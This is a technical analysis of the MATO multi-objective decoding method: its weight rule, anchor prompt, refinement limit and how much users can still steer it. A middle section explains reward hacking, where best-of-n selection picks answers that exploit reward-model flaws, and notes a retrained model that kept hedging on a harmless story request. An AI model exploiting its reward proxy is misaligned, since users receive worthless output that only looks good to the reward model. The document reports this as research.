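Using the running mean, which divides R_k by n after n tokens, has the same effect in the weight rule as multiplying τ by n. The penalty then counts once per token and grows as fast as the rewards. In the example with a constant gap of 0.02, the odds between the weights change by only 2%, whether the text has 50 tokens or 500. A τ that grows with the square root of the length, as in the theory of Hedge, lies between the two rules. If τ starts at 1, the odds change by a factor of 1.56 after 500 tokens.

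In the moving average, a reward loses half its influence after 14 tokens and about two-thirds after 20. An early imbalance therefore fades, and the rest of the text does not have to make up for it. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is why the moving average did best.

But both alternatives also weaken the signal, and the test does not separate this effect from that of the change in memory. A moving average is a fading sum divided by 20, so using it at τ = 1 is like using the fading sum at τ = 20. Drawing "glacial" would multiply the odds between the weights by 1.12 instead of 10. Even if one objective led by 0.3 on every token, equal prior weights would move only to 0.43 and 0.57. Unless the typical gaps are much larger, the moving-average decoder behaves much like one with fixed weights. Its better scores might then suggest that less reweighting is better, although fixed weights did worse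 in the earlier ablation. Running the moving average at τ = 0.05 would keep the strength of the sum and change only the memory.

The differences are also small for a sample of 100 queries. The worst scores of 1.87, 1.83 and 1.90 are averages of whole numbers, so they correspond to totals of 187, 183 and 190 points. The average scores come from 400 ratings, with totals of 1,105, 1,139 and 1,151. They are somewhat stronger evidence that the plain sum is not the best choice.

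Whether forgetting is desirable depends on what the user wants to balance. A decoder with a memory of twenty tokens, roughly one sentence, pushes every sentence to be both helpful and funny, and a joke in the first paragraph no longer counts in the second. The sum is better for a reader who is content with one good joke in the whole answer. Forgetting is better for a guide to medication, which should be clear throughout, because a very clear opening does not make up for a confusing end.

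### The anchor prompt sharpens the distribution

Two parts of MATO are meant to stabilise the text. The first, the anchor prompt, steadies the text when the weights swing, but multiplying its distribution with the others also makes less common words less likely. In the running example with equal weights, the single-objective product gives "glacial" a probability of 0.20 and the anchor gives it 0.25, but their combination gives it only 0.14. "Long" rises to 0.62, although neither distribution gives it more than 0.50. This happens because multiplying distributions that broadly agree favours words that are already likely over less common ones, which often carry the humour. Taking the square root of the product before rescaling would remove this effect and give "glacial" 0.22.

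The sharpening helps the weight rule, because fewer unusual words mean fewer large swings. But it also reduces variety, which matters more for a story than for instructions.

### Where the refinement steps lead

The second part, the refinement, uses the update from Amulet. Zhang and colleagues designed that update to treat each token as a separate learning problem, so the 80 rounds start again at every token. The weight rule, however, carries its history through the whole text.

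Let p be the base distribution, π′ the merged distribution, and π_t the result of round t. With n = t − 1 for the number of earlier rounds, the update is

log π_t = [ η · Σ u_j + n · λ · η · log π′ + log π_(t−1) ] / (n · λ · η + 1) + constant

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds and u_j = α · (log π_j − log p) is the reward for moving away from the base model. The settings are α = 0.5 for the strength of that reward, λ = 1 for the penalty on leaving the merged distribution, and η = 10 for the step size.

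Luo and colleagues do not say where these rounds lead, but we can derive it from the formula. Suppose that the rounds converge to a distribution π∞. As n grows, log π_(t−1) and the 1 in the denominator become negligible, and the average of the u_j approaches α · (log π∞ − log p). This leaves

log π∞ = (α/λ) · (log π∞ − log p) + log π′ + constant

Collecting the terms with π∞ gives

log π∞ = ( log π′ − (α/λ) · log p ) / ( 1 − α/λ ) + constant

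and with α = 0.5 and λ = 1,

π∞(y) ∝ π′(y)² / p(y)

The refinement squares the merged distribution and divides the result by the base model's distribution. The rounds converge as long as α is smaller than λ. At α = 0.9, the exponent of the merged distribution would be 10 instead of 2, and at α = 1 the rounds would not converge.

After every round, the distribution has the same form as in the limit, with an exponent of x on the merged distribution and 1 − x on the base distribution. The formula gives x = 1.45 after 2 rounds, 1.81 after 10, 1.93 after 80 and 1.95 after 160, so most of the change happens early. Because the form stays the same, the program could compute the final distribution in one step instead of 80. That would save time, since Luo and colleagues found that latency grows roughly linearly with the number of rounds. They also report that 80 rounds worked best and that too many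 may distort the direction of the optimisation. The formula gives little reason to expect such distortion, because doubling the rounds from 80 to 160 hardly changes the distribution. If the program follows the published formula, any decline after 80 rounds is more likely due to chance.

The next table follows the three words through the whole procedure, with weights of 0.18 on helpfulness and 0.82 on humour.

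| Next token | Base model | Single-objective product | Multiplied by the anchor | Limit of the refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| unproductive | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| glacial | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Here the anchor weakens the push towards humour, and the refinement then makes it stronger than it was before the anchor. The refinement carries the same risk of exaggeration as OPAD's formula with β set to 1, because it has the same form. The only difference is that it starts from the merged distribution instead of a single prompted one.

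Dividing by the base probability is most dangerous for very rare words. Suppose a word with a base probability of one in a million competes with an ordinary word that has a probability of 0.5 under every prompt. With OPAD's formula at β = 1, the rare word becomes more likely than the ordinary one once the prompt raises its probability to 0.07%. In MATO, the anchor and the single-objective prompts would all have to raise it to about 1.9%. The anchor's sharpening thus offsets part of the danger from the refinement. This may help explain why OPAD lost quality on the original requests in Luo and colleagues' test and MATO did not.

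If the prompts had no effect, the anchor would square the base distribution and the refinement would raise the exponent to three, which is equivalent to dividing the sampling temperature by three. In a test, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the average surrogate reward only from 0.33 to 0.30. This small decline would be expected if the distribution was already sharp, but the test measured only the surrogate reward, not the quality of the answers.

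In the experiments, setting α to 0, which switches off the reward for leaving the base model, lowered performance considerably. So did setting λ to 0, which removes the pull towards the merged distribution. According to the formula, the exponents grow without limit as λ approaches 0, and the decoder picks whichever word the prompts have boosted most relative to the base model, however unlikely that word is.

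### Over-correction and over-optimisation

An overly strong correction can also make the text worse on the objective it is meant to improve, because the reward is only a proxy for what the user wants. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its typical result as nonsensical text.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, the score given by the large model rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

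Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study reward hacking during decoding in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. The more answers a program compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose estimated reward is higher than its true reward. They call the point at which the true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold.

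Suppose, for example, that the proxy reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equals the true reward up to 0.9, but that every answer scoring above 0.9 exploits a flaw in the reward model and is worthless.

| Answers compared | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
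| 8 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The true reward peaks at three answers (0.492, compared with 0.486 for two), while the proxy reward keeps rising. With 16 answers, the true reward is far lower than with no selection.

Theorem 1 of Khalaf and colleagues states that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the optimisation gets stronger. The conditions cover best-of-n and exponential tilting by a single reward. Although the theorem's title calls reward hacking inevitable, it allows four patterns. The true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Its practical value is that a developer can search for the best setting without worrying about several separate peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' own search method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. (Its name refers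 to caution about the proxy, not to the Hedge algorithm.)

This theory applies to a decoder with fixed weights, because its weighted reward counts as a single reward and 1/β sets the strength. If the weights move, the reward that the decoder optimises changes from token to token and the theory no longer applies. The theorem then does not guarantee that a sweep of τ has only one peak, and the best τ for one kind of request may be wrong for another.

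Few direct measurements exist for decoders that balance several objectives. The clearest comes from the RMOD experiments, where the worst-case win rate fell when the number of complete answers to choose from rose from 8 to 16. In an example from retraining, Luo and colleagues asked a model trained with a weight of 0.7 on humour for a story about nuclear physics, and its output repeated that it was not sure it should answer. They attribute such answers to weaknesses in the reward models.

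MATO's weights protect against this because they always sum to 1. Even if humour takes all the weight, the product is the distribution of the model prompted for humour, which neglects helpfulness but still produces ordinary sentences. Only the refinement goes beyond what any of the prompts produced, so broken text is more likely to come from the refinement, and a one-sided answer from an unsuitable τ.

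Noisy reward estimates also bias the weight rule, as in the auction problem but in the opposite direction. The rule shifts weight toward the objective with the lowest estimated reward, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. If a text serves four objectives equally well and each estimated total has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest total is on average 1.03 below the true value. With ten objectives, it is 1.54 below. As τ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the objective with the most negative error. A larger τ spreads the weight and reduces the effect of any single error. This is a reason to raise τ when there are many objectives or the surrogates are unreliable.

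Pessimistic reward models, a remedy used in training, would make this problem worse. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes reward models designed not to overestimate unfamiliar answers. With an ordinary reward model, training without a KL penalty produced a much worse model than training with one, but with a pessimistic reward model the penalty was unnecessary. Pessimism would likewise make the tilt less likely to choose words whose reward is uncertain. But MATO's weight rule gives more weight to objectives with lower estimated rewards, so the objective with the least reliable reward would gain influence over the text. A designer who wanted pessimistic rewards would have to use them only for choosing words and keep unbiased estimates for setting the weights.

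## Whether the user's weights still steer the output

A user who gives humour a weight of 0.2 expects it to lag behind helpfulness. But when humour lags, MATO raises its weight in the same way whether the user ranked it low or the model's output fell short on it. Luo and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to preserve the user's control, and the weight rule shows how much it preserves.

### A lead that stops growing

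Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two weights gives

ln(w_1/w_2) = ln(u_1/u_2) − (R_1 − R_2)/τ

The log-odds of the current weights equal the log-odds of the prior minus the reward gap divided by τ. Solving for the gap gives

R_1 − R_2 = τ · [ ln(u_1/u_2) − ln(w_1/w_2) ]

If the weights settle, the right side is constant, so the gap stops growing. The prior contributes τ · ln(u_1/u_2) to the gap. At τ = 1, this is ln 4 = 1.39 for a prior of 0.8 and 0.2, and zero for an equal prior. For the same settled weights, preferring helpfulness four to one therefore shifts the gap by 1.39 in helpfulness's favor compared with an equal prior, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. In the running example, the single word "glacial" moves the gap by 2.30.

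The settled weights don't depend on the prior either, as long as the prompts stay the same. They settle at the resting point described earlier, where both rewards grow equally fast on average. In the example with three candidate words, that point was a humour weight of 0.57. If one user asked for 0.2 and another for 0.5, their weights would start at those values, but both weights would drift to 0.57. A fixed weight of 0.2 would stay there, and the gap between the two rewards would grow with every token.

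| Weight rule (τ = 1) | Prior (helpfulness / humour) | Settled humour weight | Share of "glacial" | Helpfulness lead after 100 tokens | After 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 14% | 10 | 50 |
| Fixed | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.20 | 6% | 49 | 243 |
| MATO, sum of rewards | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.57 | 16% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MATO, sum of rewards | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.57 | 16% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| MATO, running mean | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.52 | 14% | 7 | 37 |
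| MATO, running mean | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.27 | 8% | 40 | 200 |

(These figures use the invented probabilities from earlier, leave out the refinement and ignore the random swings around the resting point.)

Over 100 tokens, changing the prior from equal weights to 0.8 and 0.2 adds 39 to the lead under fixed weights, but only 1.39 under MATO. The running mean, which Luo and colleagues tried to counter the effects of length, adds 33, so it keeps most of the user's influence. With the mean, the identity applies to the gap per token, so the total lead can keep growing.

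Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for humour mean different things under the two approaches. If the weights are fixed, one unit of helpfulness is worth four units of humour throughout the text. Under MATO, the weights give helpfulness a head start, and the rule treats any further lag in humour as neglect. This may be enough for a user who wants both qualities and cares only slightly more about one, but it works badly for a user who wants a serious answer with an occasional light touch.

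When the weights don't settle, the prior only delays their shift. In the earlier case, where an objective falls behind by 0.02 per token whatever its weight, a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.5 delays the same shift in weight by 1.39/0.02 = 69 tokens.

The lead that the prior provides is proportional to τ, so it would be 13.9 at τ = 10 and 0.14 at τ = 0.1. The sweep that favoured τ = 1 could not measure this effect, because all its queries weighted their preferences equally, which made ln(u_1/u_2) zero. A higher τ might give the user more control but balance the objectives less well.

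### MATO's test with helpfulness and humour

Luo and colleagues tested steerability on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They described helpfulness as providing useful resources and suggestions, and humour as being cheerful and amusing. They lowered the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, scored the answers with two existing reward models, one for each objective, and plotted the average rewards for each method.

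The training-based methods (reinforcement learning on combined rewards, Rewards-in-Context and the fixed-weight decoder MOD) produced smooth fronts with well-spaced points, but their rewards were generally lower than those of the training-free methods. The plain prompt and OPAD, which received the weights as text, reached high rewards, but their points were unevenly spread. MATO had the best front among the training-free methods, which is the main evidence that a user can steer it with unequal weights.

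The trained models' low rewards are surprising because Luo and colleagues trained them on the training set of the same dataset, using the same two reward models that scored the test. They suggest that a difference between the training and test data caused the low rewards. They also say that training makes models more prone to exploit weaknesses in the reward models, but this would raise the trained models' scores. The training may have worked less well than it could have, so the test is weak evidence that training-free steering achieves higher rewards in general.

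A Pareto front also doesn't fully measure steerability. It shows which combinations of rewards a method can reach, but the user also needs to know which weights produce each combination. A method could have an excellent front and still give a funnier answer at a humour weight of 0.4 than at 0.6.

Two of the six settings, 1/0 and 0/1, involve no reweighting, because a prior weight of zero stays zero and all the weight remains on one objective. These settings often form the ends of a front and determine how wide it is. Only the four settings in between test whether the user keeps control while the weights move. If the weights settled in those four, the prior would contribute leads of 1.39, 0.41, −0.41 and −1.39 at τ = 1, a range of 2.77. The identity therefore implies that long answers will give four points close together and two far away at the ends. Comparing answers of different lengths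 would test this, since short ones may end before the weights settle.

### Weight traces and a story about nuclear physics

The paper also traces rewards and weights within single responses. In the equal-weight traces described earlier, the two rewards stayed close. In another response, where the user prior was 0.2 for evidence and 0.8 for implications, the rewards started similar, but the reward for implications soon moved ahead and was still higher at the end.

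This trace shows that the rule can leave a preferred objective in the lead, as the identity predicts. It cannot show how much of the lead came from the prior, because the equal-weight traces involve different objectives. The model might have written about implications more easily than evidence whatever the weights. Running the same query with both priors would show how much the prior contributed.

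Luo and colleagues compared responses to the request "Can you tell me a story about nuclear physics?" under two sets of weights. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on humour, MATO wrote a story about scientists in an underground laboratory that compared the strong nuclear force to a superhero's grip and explained how fission powers reactors and fusion powers the stars. With the weights reversed, it wrote about Dr. Atom, who tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy with a particle accelerator and ends up covered in cereal. Rewards-in-Context, with the reversed weights, produced a few sentences about the Big Bang that were neither funny nor about nuclear physics.

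The two MATO stories clearly differ in the requested direction, but the paper's commentary overstates how helpful the second one remains. It describes that story as grounded in concepts such as fission, neutrons, protons and chain reactions. The printed text mentions uranium-235, an accelerator and a reactor in the kitchen, but none of those four concepts, and a reader would learn almost no physics from it.

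Reversing these weights changes the prior's contribution to the lead by only 1.69 at τ = 1, which seems too little to turn a science lesson into a farce. One likely explanation is that the opening matters most. The decoder chooses the first token with exactly the user's weights, and a story that begins with Dr. Atom tends to stay funny. Later jokes may also add little to the surrogate reward, because after a comic opening the base model is likely to produce jokes even without the humour prompt. A small lead in surrogate reward can therefore accompany a large difference in the text.

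### The weights also appear in the anchor prompt

MATO's fixed anchor prompt may be another explanation for the stories. It includes the user's weights and instructs the model to attend to each objective in proportion to them. The weights therefore enter the decoder twice, and the Pareto test changed both inputs at once.

The plain prompt used the same template and produced an uneven front, so the prompt text alone does not explain MATO's result. But the text may have a larger effect inside MATO, where the refinement amplifies the merged distribution's differences from the base model. Lee and colleagues showed with MAESTRO that a model can follow percentages in its prompt after being trained to do so, but MATO's base models were not trained this way. MATO's ablation doesn't settle the question either, because it used queries with equal weights.

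The weight rule may even cancel much of the anchor's steering. Suppose an anchor prompt with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 raises the anchor's probability of "unproductive" from 0.30 to 0.42 and lowers that of "glacial" from 0.25 to 0.13. With fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the share of "glacial" would fall from 6% to 3%. Under MATO, humour would lag at first, so its weight would rise until both rewards grew equally fast again. The humour weight would then be 0.82 and the share of "glacial" would be 15%, compared with 16% before the anchor changed. Helpfulness would lead by 2.9 instead of 1.7, and its lead would then stop growing.

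The same applies to any steady push towards one objective, because the rule corrects the resulting gap whatever its cause. The anchor can still have a lasting effect on the opening of the text and on qualities that the surrogate rewards do not capture.

### Research on measuring steerability

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a model controllable if its behaviour varies systematically with the user's stated preferences, and they look for a monotonic relationship between the two. Fixed weights can fail this test, as their toy task shows. A simulated fisherman can either catch fish or gather wood. The researchers trained agents on a weighted sum of the two rewards, at nine weightings from 0.1/0.9 to 0.9/0.1, and one objective dominated the results. This would be expected if the hourly yield of each good is constant, because the best plan is then to spend every hour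 on whichever earns more weighted reward. Decoders with a KL penalty are less prone to switch abruptly between objectives, because tilting changes probabilities gradually as the weights change.

The MOC method trains one model to read the user's weights from its prompt. The training objective combines the weighted reward with a penalty that applies when the average squared difference between the rewards and the weights exceeds a threshold. The weights therefore serve as targets, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 set target rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. This makes steerability easy to measure, but the rewards must be on a common scale. On its own, the penalty would also favour a model with rewards of exactly 0.8 and 0.2 over one that reached 0.9 on both.

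A monotonic relationship is a minimum requirement. MATO could meet it and still give the user very little control, because a lead of 1.39 is larger than one of 0.41 even if neither makes a noticeable difference in a long text. A useful test also has to measure the size of the change and check whether other qualities changed with it.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both. Their task is to rewrite a text, and they describe each version by its reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let z_0 be the position of the original on these scales, z* the position that the user requests and ẑ the position of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. To see where the error comes from, the researchers split it into two parts:

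- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance from z_0 to z*.
- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance from z_0 to ẑ. It measures side effects.

Suppose the user asks only for an increase of 0.4 in reading difficulty, and the rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. A test that measured only reading difficulty would show an error of just 0.1 and miss the rise in formality.

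Chang and colleagues tested language models available by early 2025 on 64 texts with 32 goals each. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random choices, and a median orthogonality of 0.72. Within model families, larger models changed the requested qualities more accurately but had almost as many side effects as smaller ones. When asked for a harder text, Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make it more formal. Its error was 0.40 when the user wanted both changes but 0.54 when the user wanted them in opposite directions.

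More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left severe side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.40, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4.1 with one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.03. The model could therefore produce the right rewrites, but rarely did.

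In a simpler test that varied only difficulty and formality, reinforcement learning on the steering error reduced the average error from 0.30 to 0.12. Average orthogonality did not improve (0.15 before and 0.16 after), partly because the untrained model had copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects without doing the task. When the researchers rewarded only low side effects, miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46.

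These measures only partly apply to weights. A request for 80% helpfulness and 20% humour does not specify how funny the text should be, so there is no target against which to measure miscalibration. Side effects are easier to measure, because any quality the user didn't mention should stay the same.

Two studies of activation steering, which adds a learned direction to a model's internal activations, show how to do this on a larger scale. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, recorded how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering one behaviour could change a second even if steering the second did not change the first. Their size depended mainly on the target behaviour, and the model's unsteered representations helped to predict their direction. *Does Steering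 Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts at several steering strengths. Its measures include the trait being steered, language quality, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and safety.

These effects may be larger or smaller in decoders that change only the output probabilities, but the same tests would suit them. MATO's developers tested part of this by checking how well its answers served the original request. They did not check whether asking for more humour also made the text less formal or less accurate. The refinement could amplify such changes, and the weight rule would not correct them because it tracks only the objectives on the user's list.

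### Separating the prompt's effect from the weights'

An experiment could separate the two routes by giving the anchor prompt and the weight rule different weights. Let s be the humour weight stated in the anchor prompt and u the humour weight in the prior. Each would take the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in all 16 combinations, including contradictory ones such as s = 0.2 with u = 0.8. Each combination would run under three weight rules (fixed weights, MATO's sum of rewards and the running mean). The rest of the prompt's wording, the refinement and the base model would stay the same.

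The effect of the prompt is the average change in the scores when s goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and u stays constant, and the effect of the weights is the average change when u goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and s stays constant. Judges or reward models outside the decoder would have to supply the scores, because MATO's rule acts to keep the surrogate rewards close together. A sample of human comparisons could show whether readers notice the difference.

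The queries should call for answers of about 500 tokens, and the judges should score the first and last 100 tokens separately. If MATO's weights settle, changing the prior should shift the surrogate gap by about 2.77 at τ = 1, after both 100 and 500 tokens. Under fixed weights, the effect should be larger after 500 tokens. If the user's influence lies mostly in the opening, the judges' scores will differ more between priors in the first 100 tokens than in the last 100. But if the last 100 tokens follow u just as closely under the sum of rewards, the fixed lead matters less in practice than the identity suggests.

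To measure side effects, the researchers would also compare each answer with the unsteered model's answer to the same query on length, reading difficulty, formality and factual accuracy. They would repeat the test at τ = 3 and τ = 10, using only MATO's own rule, to see how much control users regain at a higher temperature and how much balance the answers lose.

With 200 queries, the 48 main conditions would produce 9,600 answers. Luo and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per token for two objectives in parallel. At that speed, generating the answers would take about 160 hours on similar hardware.
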